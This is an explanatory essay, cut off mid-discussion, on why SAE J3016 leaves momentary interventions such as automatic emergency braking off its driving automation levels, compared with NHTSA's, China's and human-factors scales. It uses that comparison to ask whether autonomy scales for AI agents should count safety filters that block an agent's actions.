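# Why SAE J3016 excludes momentary-intervention systems such as automatic emergency braking, and whether AI agent autonomy scales should exclude safety filters

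## Driving automation levels, emergency interventions and safety filters

SAE J3016 is a voluntary taxonomy that sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive anywhere a person could. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014 and most recently revised it in September 2026. Carmakers, regulators and journalists use these levels when they call a car "Level 2" or "Level 4". The scale covers systems that do some or all of the driving on a sustained basis, which roughly means continuously, from one event on the road to the next. It therefore excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision ahead looks imminent but acts for only a few seconds.

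Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of driving automation levels before 2014. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE largely adopted those levels, added one at the top for full automation and wrote the supporting definitions. The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), fully defined only the upper levels and described the lower ones as points of reference.

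SAE calls use of J3016 "entirely voluntary" and notes in the scope statement of the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), that the document "is not a safety standard". SAE does not rank Level 4 above Level 2 on merit, and a feature is not unsafe just because it falls short of Level 4. A manufacturer assigns a level to a feature according to what its engineers designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm the choice. Levels apply to features, not whole cars, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the level at any moment depends on which of them is running.

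### The driving task and the people in the car

Each SAE level divides one job, the dynamic driving task, between a person and a machine. The task is the real-time work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. To define the task's limits, SAE International uses a distinction from J. A. Michon's 1985 work on driver behaviour, which separated strategic effort (planning the trip), tactical effort (deciding to overtake, choosing a speed) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). The task includes tactical and operational effort but excludes strategic decisions such as where to go and when to leave. A navigation app that picks the route therefore automates none of the driving task.

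Driving automation sometimes fails, for example when a radar sensor breaks, or reaches the limit of the conditions its designers built it for, for example when a car using a motorway-only feature reaches the end of the motorway. SAE calls the response the fallback. A person performing the fallback either takes over the driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, such as on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. A system performing the fallback brings the car to that stop. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system may handle a traffic jam without help but have no reliable way to get the car to safety when a sensor fails.

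People in the car have one of three roles:

- A **driver** performs some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time.
- A **fallback-ready user** appears only at Level 3. This person need not supervise the system, but must be able to drive and must respond when the system issues a request to take over. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.
- A **passenger** has no part in operating the vehicle.

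The same person can be a driver on the slip road, a passenger on the motorway once a Level 4 feature is running, and a driver again at the exit. A role is what someone is meant to do under the system's design, whether or not they do it, so a fallback-ready user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user.

The table's second and third columns together make up SAE's 2026 descriptor for each level. The roles and the older names, which are still in common use, come from the 2021 edition.

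| Level | What the system does | What remains for the human | Role of the person in the car | Name in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | – | Driver | No Driving Automation |
| 1 | Driver support for steering OR speed | Continual driver supervision necessary and driver intervention when needed | Driver | Driver Assistance |
| 2 | Driver support for steering AND speed | Continual driver supervision necessary and driver intervention when needed | Driver | Partial Driving Automation |
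| 3 | Automated driving under defined conditions | Human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction | Fallback-ready user | Conditional Driving Automation |
| 4 | Automated driving under defined conditions | Human driving not needed to mitigate risk | Passenger | High Driving Automation |
| 5 | Automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive | Human driving not needed | Passenger | Full Driving Automation |

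SAE International changed the descriptors to make the differences between levels easier to grasp, but warns that they are not the definitions. Up to Level 2, the person is driving the whole time. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1. Combining it with a feature that steers to keep the car in its lane makes Level 2, but the driver must still watch the road and correct mistakes. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is running, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback, so nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system is not restricted to particular places, speeds or weather, though a snowstorm that would stop a competent human driver may stop it too.

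### How the emergency systems work

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and electronic stability control are active safety systems, which sense danger and warn or act to avoid a collision or reduce its severity. SAE groups lane keeping assistance with driver assistance, but it also waits for a trigger, intervenes and then stops.

AEB monitors the path ahead, typically with radar, a camera or both. Software estimates how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing, and uses this to predict whether a crash is coming. Exponent (2024), an engineering consultancy, describes the usual order of events. The system first warns the driver with a sound, a vibration or a visual signal, to give them a chance to react. If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brakes. If the driver responds but a crash is still imminent, the system also intervenes, and can add force to the driver's own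 braking. The intervention ends when the car has stopped or the danger has passed. Drivers can often end it sooner. On buses and lorries under European rules, the driver can override both the warning and the braking by deliberately turning the wheel or pressing hard on the accelerator.

Electronic stability control corrects skids. Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel and how fast the car is rotating, and a computer compares the path the driver is steering for with the path the car is taking. When the two differ because the rear is sliding out or the front is sliding straight ahead, the system brakes individual wheels and often cuts engine power, which turns the car back towards the driver's intended path. The system releases the brakes once the two paths match again, and the driver may notice little more than a flashing dashboard light.

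Lane keeping assistance uses a camera to find the lane markings. If the car drifts towards a line with no indicator on, the system nudges the steering, or brakes the wheels on one side, only until the car heads back into its lane. The driver can override it by steering normally. Lane keeping assistance is easy to confuse with lane centring, which steers continuously and counts as Level 1.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the timescale for AEB. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, the driver does nothing, and the brakes slow the car at a constant 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. With *v* for speed and *a* for deceleration, the braking distance and braking time are:

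*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

*v* / *a* = 20 / 8 = 2.5 s

If the brakes take hold 0.2 s after the trigger, the car travels another 20 × 0.2 = 4 m. The system must therefore trigger the brakes 29 m from the obstacle, 1.45 s before the car would otherwise hit it. The braking then lasts 2.5 s.

A small error in timing has a large effect. If braking should start 25 m from the obstacle but the trigger comes 0.2 s late, only 21 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 21) = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h. By then it has 16% of its initial kinetic energy, so braking still makes the collision less severe. Actual figures differ because real brakes build up force gradually, roads get wet and obstacles move.

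Higher speeds make all this harder because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 62 mph, the same calculation puts the trigger point about 54 m away. In the United States, AEB is already close to universal, but a demanding federal standard is still years away. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have kept a 2016 promise to put AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The promise required little of those systems, which could qualify by taking 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph. The federal standard requires systems that can prevent crashes with other vehicles at up to 62 mph. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the standard stems from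 a 2021 law in which Congress called for systems that alert the driver and then brake if the driver fails to.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years longer than planned. It announced the proposal in a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The regulator also asked for data on false positives, where a car brakes hard unnecessarily. An emergency braking system can fail by not preventing a collision or by braking when it shouldn't, and unexpected braking carries its own risks.

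### AI agents and their filters

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. For example, an agent can book a flight by searching for options, comparing them, filling in the form and paying. An agent may take hundreds of steps to carry out an instruction, and a person may look at none of them. An agent autonomy scale uses levels to grade how far an agent acts without a human. At the low end, a person might approve every action, and at the high end, the agent might work alone for days.

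A safety filter is a component, separate from the agent's own decision process, that checks proposed actions or outputs and can block or change them. Some filters apply fixed rules. Others, called safety classifiers, use a trained model to judge whether an input, output or action is allowed.

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to email last month's invoices to her accountant. The agent writes the email but attaches a spreadsheet of customers' card numbers by mistake. A filter scans the attachment, detects the card numbers and blocks the email before it is sent. The agent receives an error, searches the folder again, attaches the invoices and sends them. The filter is active for a fraction of a second, and the owner never learns that it blocked an email.

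This is much like AEB, except that the owner was not doing the task when the filter intervened, whereas a driver at Level 0 is driving when the brakes come on. The question is whether such a filter should affect the agent's level. If it does, the shop's agent may change level when a developer switches the filter on, although the owner does nothing differently. If it does not, an agent with a strict filter and an agent with none can have the same level, and a buyer cannot tell from the level which would have sent out the card numbers.

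An autonomy scale for AI agents could treat safety filters in three ways. It could exclude them, as SAE J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking, on the ground that a brief intervention doesn't change the human's role. It could include them, so that the scale covers every automatic override, however short. Or it could classify them separately, describing an agent by both its autonomy level and the interventions that can stop it.

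## The SAE position: a brief intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged

SAE argues that automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not belong on the scale because a level of driving automation describes how a person and a system divide the driving task, and an intervention of two or three seconds does not change that division. The person was driving before the intervention began and is still supposed to be driving while it lasts.

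In the 2021 edition, SAE International reasons that the person's job changes as a system takes on more of the driving, so engineers can sort systems by the job they leave to the person. They do this with five questions: whether the feature controls either steering or speed, whether it controls both at once, whether it also detects and responds to objects and events on the road, whether it performs the fallback, and whether its designers restricted it to particular conditions. None of these questions is about how many crashes the feature prevents.

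SAE also lists the person's duties at each level. A Level 0 driver has one duty, which is to perform the entire driving task. A Level 1 driver has four: doing the driving that the feature does not do, supervising the feature and stepping in when necessary, deciding when to switch it on and off, and taking back the whole task at once if needed. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, therefore gives up controlling speed but takes on the last three duties. AEB leaves the driver's duties unchanged, because its designers do not expect the driver to supervise the radar or to rely on the car to brake for queues.

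SAE recognises the rest of the vehicle as a third actor in driving, alongside the person and the driving automation system, and AEB belongs there. The vehicle plays a part in driving, but in SAE's account that part does not change the person's role. This holds even when AEB runs on the same processor as a lane-centring feature, because the levels classify functions, and SAE allows the two functions to share hardware and code.

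### How the exclusion clause changed

The scope statement of the first edition, published in 2014, did not include the argument about roles. It excluded from Levels 3 to 5 any system that automates some of the driving for a time but otherwise relies on a human driver, such as one that intervenes in an emergency and will "then immediately disengage". Reliance on a driver was enough to justify the exclusion while SAE International was fully defining only those three levels. But adaptive cruise control and AEB both rely on a driver, so once SAE set out to define Levels 1 and 2 fully, it needed another criterion to include adaptive cruise control and exclude AEB.

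SAE International added this exclusion in September 2016, in an edition meant to clarify the distinctions among Levels 0 to 2 and the scope of the taxonomy. The new clause excluded electronic stability control, emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because they do not perform the driving task on a sustained basis but "merely provide momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations". Because their action is momentary, it neither changes nor removes the driver's role. The same edition defined *sustained* in almost the same words that SAE used in 2021. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, a history of the standard, describes a similar shift over a longer period, from common technical terminology to a recognition of human roles.

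In June 2018, SAE International revised J3016 to correct errors and clear up misunderstandings, but left the clause unchanged. It produced the next revision, published in April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through a working group that SAE International said had members from nine countries. The two organizations dropped the word "merely" from the clause. They also explicitly excluded warning systems from the taxonomy, reasoning that a warning neither automates any of the driving task nor changes the driver's role in it, and cited a German framework that puts brief interventions in a separate category.

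In 2021, SAE International added a clause to J3016 acknowledging that active safety systems are excluded from driving automation "even though they perform automated functions". The clause seems to answer the objection that a computer must count as automation if it detects a lorry, predicts a crash and brakes without human help. SAE accepts that this braking is automatic. But its scale covers only systems that perform some or all of the driving task on a sustained basis, which is what it means by "driving automation".

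A passage elsewhere in the 2021 edition supports this reading, although SAE does not connect the two. SAE International explains its preference for "automation" over "autonomous" by treating automation as the use of devices to replace human labour. Adaptive cruise control replaces some labour, since the driver no longer has to work the pedals to keep a gap from the car ahead. AEB is not supposed to replace any, because the driver has as much driving to do with it as without it.

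The September 2026 edition has 52 pages, up from 41, and new descriptors for Levels 1 to 5, but SAE International kept the exclusion clause word for word, including the half-sentence about automated functions. If anything, the new descriptors make the clause more necessary. Level 1 is now "Driver support for steering OR speed", with continual supervision by the driver. A reader who knew only that phrase could easily classify AEB as Level 1, because AEB supports the driver and acts on speed. The descriptor omits the word "sustained", which still limits the scope of the whole document.

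The exclusion may also reflect how SAE divides work among its committees. According to SAE International's page for the 2018 edition, the committee that maintains J3016 concentrates on Levels 3 to 5 and does not focus on stability control, emergency braking or lane keeping assistance, which other committees cover. SAE also has a separate document, J3063, for the vocabulary of active safety. The J3016 committee therefore had little reason to build its scale around those systems. This does not weaken the argument about roles, but that argument was probably not the only reason for the exclusion.

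### "Sustained" does not mean "long"

In clause 3.28 of the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International defines *sustained* operation as performing part or all of the driving task "both between and across external events". This differs from the everyday sense of the word, which suggests duration, so AEB does not fail the test simply because it acts for only a couple of seconds. An external event is anything in the driving environment that calls for a response from whoever or whatever is driving. SAE's examples are other vehicles, lane markings and traffic signs. Most events are ordinary, and even a gentle bend in the lane counts.

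To count as sustained, a system has to keep doing its part of the driving when nothing is happening, respond when something does happen, and carry on afterwards. SAE sets no minimum duration, and some of its own examples are short. A parking feature that steers the car into a space while the driver works the pedals is Level 1, though the manoeuvre may take only half a minute. A feature that overtakes a single slower vehicle on a motorway, with nobody supervising, is Level 3.

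A rough calculation shows that how long a feature operates has little to do with whether it has a level. Suppose the overtaking feature passes a lorry at a relative speed of 5 m/s and has to gain 60 m on it, counting the length of the lorry and the gaps in front and behind. The manoeuvre takes 60 / 5 = 12 seconds. Now suppose that AEB brakes the car ten times on one journey, for 2.5 seconds each time, giving a total of 25 seconds, more than twice as long. Only the overtaking feature has a level, because AEB leaves the speed entirely to the driver between emergencies.

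The overtaking feature also differs from AEB in how it starts. A person activates it to hand over part of the driving, and for those twelve seconds it must handle whatever comes up, such as the lorry drifting towards the line or a car ahead slowing down. AEB starts when a hazard triggers it, and it takes over only the response to that hazard. How a system starts is not part of SAE's definition, but it is a decent rule of thumb, since from Level 1 upwards SAE makes the user responsible for deciding whether to engage the system.

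Conventional cruise control, the older kind that holds a set speed and has no radar, fails the test for the opposite reason. It can run for three hours without a break, so it does very well between events. But when the car in front brakes, it goes on holding 70 mph until the driver intervenes. SAE concludes that it does not provide sustained operation and puts it in the same position as AEB. AEB responds to events and does nothing in between, while conventional cruise control works in between and ignores the events. (It does open the throttle on a hill, so SAE evidently does not treat a gradient as an event.)

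The table applies the 2021 definition to seven features. The last column gives the highest level SAE would assign to each one on its own. "None above 0" reflects an ambiguity about Level 0, discussed later.

| Feature | Between events | When an event occurs | Sustained? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Watches the road but leaves speed to the driver | Brakes to avoid or soften a collision, then stops | No | None above 0 |
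| Anti-lock brakes | Leave braking to the driver | Ease and reapply brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock | No | None above 0 |
| Electronic stability control | Compares the car's path with the steering but leaves both to the driver | Brakes individual wheels until the skid ends | No | None above 0 |
| Lane keeping assistance | Leaves steering to the driver | Nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line | No | None above 0 |
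| Lane centring | Steers continuously | Follows the lane as it bends and goes on steering | Yes | 1 |
| Conventional cruise control | Holds a set speed | Does nothing about other vehicles or signs | No | None above 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a set speed or a gap | Slows for the vehicle ahead, then resumes | Yes | 1 |

Lane keeping assistance and lane centring can use the same camera and steering motor, and a software update could in principle turn the first into the second. The car would then steer all the time instead of only near the edge of the lane, and the driver would have a feature to supervise, which is the change SAE's levels are meant to capture.

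The table also shows that a feature's pattern of action, not its purpose, determines whether SAE gives it a level. SAE describes active safety systems as designed mainly for safety rather than comfort or convenience, but that purpose doesn't explain their exclusion, since conventional cruise control is a comfort feature and gets no level either.

The industry's vocabulary is confusing because many people use "driver assistance", SAE's 2021 name for Level 1, to describe lane keeping assistance, which has no level. SAE International acknowledges this overlap. It also does not use the popular term "advanced driver assistance systems" in its definitions, calling it too broad and imprecise because it covers warnings, emergency braking and Level 1 features.

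### A capable system with no level

The definition does not limit how sophisticated an intervention may be. In Toyota's Guardian concept, for example, a person drives at all times, but the car's sensors and software predict crashes and steer, brake or accelerate when one is coming. Guardian uses much of the same technology as Chauffeur, Toyota's parallel project to build a self-driving car. A finished Guardian might have to perceive a motorway pile-up, forecast where each vehicle will slide and find a way through in under a second.

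If Guardian acts only in such moments, it gets no level above 0. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles have existed for decades as people movers and airport shuttles, which follow a fixed, fenced-off course. Such a shuttle may be far simpler than Guardian, but it has the higher level because nobody aboard has to drive it. SAE expressly denies that a higher level implies more sophisticated technology.

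Guardian is also a hard case for the exclusion. Toyota's engineers have compared their approach to the flight controls of a modern fighter jet, where the pilot gives the commands and a computer continuously keeps the aircraft within safe limits. If the software acts only when a crash threatens, it closely resembles AEB. If it continuously corrects the driver's steering, its intervention is no longer momentary, although the person may still be driving in every ordinary sense. SAE's two reasons for the exclusion would then support different conclusions, and clause 3.28 does not clearly specify how much continuous correction counts as performing part of the driving task.

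### Whether the argument is circular

SAE's reasoning may seem circular. AEB does not change the driver's role because it is not sustained, and a note to the definition of "sustained" adds that sustained performance changes the user's role. The argument would establish nothing if each idea depended on the other for its meaning.

The definition itself avoids this problem. Its operative sentence is about acting between and across events, and roles come up only in a note, as a consequence. An engineer can tell whether a feature is sustained from what it does on an empty road and when a car cuts in, without considering the driver. Conventional cruise control confirms that being sustained is separate from changing the driver's role. It lets the driver take a foot off the accelerator for an hour, which looks like at least a small change in role, but SAE still holds that it is not sustained.

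In the 2021 edition, SAE International defines Level 0 as the driver performing the entire task, "even when enhanced by active safety systems". It defines control of the vehicle's speed as "real-time, sustained regulation" of its forward motion, and treats steering in the same way. Under these definitions, a system that brakes hard for 2.5 seconds is not controlling the speed, so the driver is still performing the entire task. This conclusion is consistent, but it follows from SAE's choice of definitions and is not a finding about drivers.

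AEB's constant monitoring makes its exclusion harder to explain. SAE counts monitoring the road as part of the driving task, and AEB does this for the whole journey, during events and between them, so the definition of "sustained", read literally, might include it. AEB is still excluded, first because the questions that sort features into levels begin with steering and speed, so a feature that only monitors never gets onto the scale. Second, AEB's monitoring duplicates the driver's without relieving the driver of any of it. SAE reasons in the same way about blind-spot warnings, which also monitor continuously. The exclusion therefore depends partly on the driver's role, because the word "sustained" would not be enough by itself.

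SAE writes as though the driver's role stays the same because the intervention is momentary, which is probably the weakest step in its argument. A carmaker could sell a feature that brakes for red lights and does nothing else, with a manual telling drivers to leave red lights to the car. Each intervention would last a few seconds, and the driver would do everything between lights. The feature looks unsustained under clause 3.28, so it would have no level, yet the carmaker would have changed what the driver is supposed to do. AEB avoids this problem because manufacturers design it as a backstop, so the driver's instructions stay the same. Systems that intervene briefly are usually designed as backstops, but they do not have to be.

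This matters little for cars. It matters more when applying the argument to other kinds of machines, because showing that an intervention is short doesn't show that it leaves the human's job unchanged.

### Outside the scale or at Level 0?

SAE's wording in J3016 can be read either way on whether AEB is on the scale at all. The scope clause excludes active safety systems from the taxonomy. In the notes to "sustained" in the 2016, 2018 and 2021 editions, SAE calls them "not classifiable (other than at level 0)". In a later clause of the 2021 edition, on how the standard relates to other kinds of driver assistance, SAE calls momentary interventions not classifiable under the taxonomy and makes no exception for Level 0.

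SAE International's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), differs again by giving AEB as an example of a Level 0 feature, alongside blind-spot and lane-departure warnings. As reproduced in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the chart limits Level 0 features to "warnings and momentary assistance". It also calls them driver support features, a term the standard reserves for Levels 1 and 2. Many more people have probably seen the chart than have read the 41-page standard, which may explain why people commonly say "AEB is Level 0".

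The most coherent reading is that Level 0 describes the driving, not the feature. SAE defines it as a person performing the entire driving task, and elsewhere writes of operating a vehicle at Level 0 with no driving automation features engaged. A car with AEB that someone is driving by hand is then at Level 0, and AEB itself has no level. If the driver switches on lane centring together with adaptive cruise control, the driving is at Level 2. AEB is still on standby, and it would be odd to say that a Level 0 feature and a Level 2 feature are now both setting the level.

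SAE's remark that vehicles with driving automation at any level may include crash avoidance features fits this reading. So does its definition of a feature, which since 2018 has covered only Levels 1 to 5, making "a Level 0 feature" strictly a contradiction. The phrase "other than at level 0" fits less well, as does a table in the standard that describes what a driving automation system does at Level 0, where by definition no such system exists. These look like loose drafting that has survived several revisions. They matter little in practice, because under every version AEB never raises a car above Level 0.

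### SAE's reply: a convention about design roles

SAE can answer most of these objections by pointing out that it presents the taxonomy as "a convention based upon reasoned agreement", not as the discovery of a natural boundary. Its drafters wanted definitions that matched existing industry practice, changed earlier work no more than necessary, and were useful to lawyers and journalists as well as engineers. A critic would have to show that drawing the line elsewhere would serve the standard's purposes better, not just that it was possible.

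The first purpose SAE lists is to clarify the human driver's role while a system is running. Its chart likewise shows the public what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Excluding AEB suits this purpose well, because the person has to drive whether or not the car has it. A separate level for cars with AEB would not change what drivers have to do, and some of them might take it as permission to relax. But the exclusion leaves out information that would matter for other purposes, such as telling a buyer how much protection a car offers.

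Because SAE defines roles by design, a driver who gets used to AEB and starts to brake late still has the driver's role but performs it badly, as does a fallback-ready user who falls asleep. Similarly, a prototype feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, because SAE bases the level on the production design rather than on what people do during the test.

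This makes the claim that AEB leaves the driver's role unchanged very hard to refute, since no evidence about how drivers behave could count against it. It also makes the claim narrower than it first sounds. SAE has not shown that drivers act the same with AEB as without it, and its argument does not depend on the answer to that empirical question.

California law draws a similar line. Under a Vehicle Code provision dating from 2012, a car with emergency braking and similar aids does not count as an "autonomous vehicle" unless those aids can drive it without a person's active control or monitoring. The provision predates J3016, so it was not based on it, and it also excludes adaptive cruise control, which SAE classifies as Level 1. The state was deciding which cars needed special rules because nobody might be driving them. For that purpose, adaptive cruise control and emergency braking belong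 together because both leave a human at the wheel.

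## The case for giving brief interventions a place on the scale

The case for including automatic emergency braking (AEB) is based on what controls the car rather than on the driver's duties. For two or three seconds, a machine controls whether and how hard the car brakes. SAE accepts that this is an automated function, and supporters of inclusion think a scale of driving automation should have a place for it.

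The ordinary meaning of "automation" supports including brief interventions. *Automation* (2003), a design standard for the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies the word to any device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human used to carry out, with no minimum duration. Automatic braking for an obstacle clearly qualifies. Stability control is less clear, since drivers have always had to correct skids but could never brake a single wheel.

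Duration is also a poor guide to importance. Emergency braking that lasts 2.5 seconds takes up 0.07% of an hour's drive, yet it may determine whether anyone gets hurt. Someone investigating a crash or writing a safety rule could reasonably care more about those seconds than about the rest of the hour, when adaptive cruise control was maintaining the following distance.

A US regulator, China's standards agencies and a line of human-factors researchers have all included brief interventions on automation scales, though in different places and for different reasons.

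### The US levels of 2013

In 2013, shortly before SAE issued J3016, NHTSA published its own scale with five levels, from 0 to 4. Its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* classes a vehicle as automated if some aspect of a safety-critical control function, such as steering, throttle or braking, occurs "without direct driver input". AEB meets this definition because it applies the brakes itself, while a system that only warns the driver does not.

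At Level 0, the driver had "complete and sole control" of the brakes, steering and throttle at all times. Taken literally, this rules out a car with AEB, because AEB sometimes works the brakes too. The agency put such cars at Level 1, "function-specific automation", and described three ways a car could qualify. The driver can hand over limited authority, as with adaptive cruise control. The vehicle can take limited authority by itself, as with stability control. Or the system can add to the driver's input, as when brake support strengthens the driver's braking in an emergency. The examples of Level 1 also include automatic braking, lane keeping and cruise control.

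At NHTSA's Level 1, the driver still has overall control and is solely responsible for safe operation, and the system "does not replace driver vigilance". NHTSA and SAE therefore largely agreed about the driver's role, but disagreed about whether that role was the right thing to grade.

The agency had practical reasons for grading control instead. Crash-avoidance systems, radio links between vehicles and self-driving cars were all arriving at once, and people were confusing them, so NHTSA placed them on a single continuum. It regarded crash-avoidance technologies as building blocks for a driverless car and was planning research along the whole range. It also identified safety-critical electronics as common to every level. The grouping makes sense for a regulator with these concerns, because a fault that causes hard braking on an empty motorway is dangerous however long the feature normally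 runs.

Level 1 became too broad. NHTSA had already made stability control compulsory on all new light vehicles from the 2011 model year, and its policy statement called it a "Level 1 technology", so every new American car was at least Level 1. A car that corrected an occasional skid had the same level as one that kept its distance from the traffic ahead for three hours. German researchers object to this grouping and prefer to classify emergency functions separately.

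In early 2016, NHTSA was still using its own 2013 scale. It promised guidance on fully autonomous vehicles, which it identified as Level 4 on that scale, in a policy update (NHTSA, 2016). The agency switched to SAE's levels that September in the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The policy made manufacturers responsible for classifying their systems by SAE's definitions, according to *对比了 11168 处修订,我们帮你划了「SAE 自动驾驶分级」更新版的全部重点*, a Chinese comparison of J3016's editions (苏, 2021).

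The stated reason was that several sets of definitions were in circulation and the field needed a single standard. The focus had also shifted. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the new policy was mainly about vehicles that can take full control of driving in at least some circumstances, and whether stability control counts as Level 1 makes little difference to those vehicles.

Carmakers had reached the same preference in an NHTSA-sponsored project. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen began work in November 2013 on detailed descriptions of the levels and on ways to test features. Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, compared the levels from NHTSA, SAE and Germany's highway institute, and found that SAE's fitted their criteria best. They argued that stability control enhances the driver's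 performance without changing the driver's role. Their report, dated March 2016, contains the argument about control "between and across events" that SAE added to J3016 six months later. The project also produced a flow chart for engineers, which Tellis presented in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. Engineers using it first decide whether a feature performs sustained control, and if it doesn't, they assign it to Level 0 without further questions.

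The US regulator, NHTSA, abandoned its 2013 scale, which included brief interventions, but this is weak evidence that including them was a mistake. NHTSA had good reasons to want a common vocabulary whatever it thought about automatic emergency braking, and it dropped the whole scale, not only the part that covered brief interventions.

### China's Level 0

China's national standard GB/T 40429, *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2021), includes AEB at the bottom of its scale. It is a recommended standard and took effect on 1 March 2022. Its six levels broadly match SAE's, but it calls Level 0 "emergency assistance", while SAE called it "No Driving Automation" in 2021.

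The Chinese technology site Leiphone explained the difference in a 2021 article, which 天天值得买 reposted as *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). A Level 0 system perceives its surroundings and can inform the driver or briefly intervene in control of the vehicle to help avoid danger, so Level 0 does not mean no driving automation.

The order of the criteria produces this result. *即日起!《汽车驾驶自动化分级》国家推荐标准正式实施* (王, 2022) lists six criteria. The first is whether the system continuously detects and responds to objects and events, and the second is whether it continuously controls steering or speed. SAE's questions begin with steering and speed. AEB monitors the road for the whole journey but controls speed only momentarily, so it meets the first Chinese criterion and fails the second, which makes it Level 0. The Chinese scale thus takes AEB's constant monitoring into account, while J3016 does not.

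AEB meets the Chinese criterion only on a generous reading, because the criterion covers both detection and response, and AEB's response is not continuous. The drafters presumably count being ready to respond as responding.

They also left out stability control and conventional cruise control, which NHTSA had included, because these systems cannot detect objects and events. The Chinese scale places collision warnings at Level 0, although NHTSA did not count warnings as automation. AEB is on both scales because it both monitors the road and applies the brakes. Anyone who thinks that brief interventions belong on a scale still has to say which of these properties qualifies them, since that determines which other systems are included.

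Giving AEB a level also let the Chinese drafters attach conditions to it. A Level 0 system must continuously perform its share of detection and response, and must release control immediately when the driver wants it to. For example, if a system is steering the car back into its lane and the driver disagrees, the driver can end the intervention by turning the wheel.

The drawback is that "Level 0" now has two meanings. Under J3016, a 1975 saloon is at Level 0 whenever someone drives it. The Chinese standard applies to vehicles with driving automation functions, so on a plain reading the saloon has no level, and a car must have such a function to be at Level 0.

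The 2021 edition is still current. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide updated to 21 November 2026, lists it as the foundational classification for Chinese automated driving law. The name of Level 0 may not have mattered much in practice. Industry figures Leiphone interviewed in 2021 disagreed about whether the new names would change anything, since companies were still using SAE's levels. Shenzhen's 2026 registration rules use the Chinese classification, but they apply to vehicles with Level 3 or 4 functions, so emergency braking alone does not bring a car under them.

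### Scales that grade the authority to decide

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their manipulators and sensors. Their ten-level scale, published long before cars could brake for themselves, grades how much control the computer has over an action. The human does everything at the lowest level, the computer proposes and the human approves in the middle, and the computer decides everything and ignores the human at the highest.

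Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. A collision warning and AEB both automate the gathering and the analysis, but the warning leaves the choice and the braking to the driver.

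Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has applied this way of thinking to cars. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011), he starts with two kinds of driver mistake: failing to do something necessary and doing something wrong. In either case, the car can warn the driver or act itself.

A warning leaves the driver in command. This fits the principle that whoever is responsible for safety should have authority, and the Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. But warnings sometimes fail because the driver has too little time, is distracted, or dismisses a correct warning for a reasonable but mistaken reason. If the car acts on its own instead, it takes authority from the driver, which fits awkwardly with both the principle and the treaty. Inagaki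 concludes that designers should still be able to allow this, because some emergencies exceed human abilities.

Japanese officials took the question of authority seriously enough to limit what emergency braking could do. Since 1991, industry, academics and government had been developing driver assistance in a national project on the premise that the driver is always in charge. The emergency braking system that Inagaki describes could brake on its own, but its designers built it to soften collisions rather than avoid them, because regulators feared that drivers would come to rely on it and stop watching the road.

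Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on such brief interventions. Adaptive cruise control gives drivers time to relax or think about the route, but an intervention lasting a few seconds frees no such time. A driver who relied on one would risk death for no benefit, with no time to step in if it went wrong.

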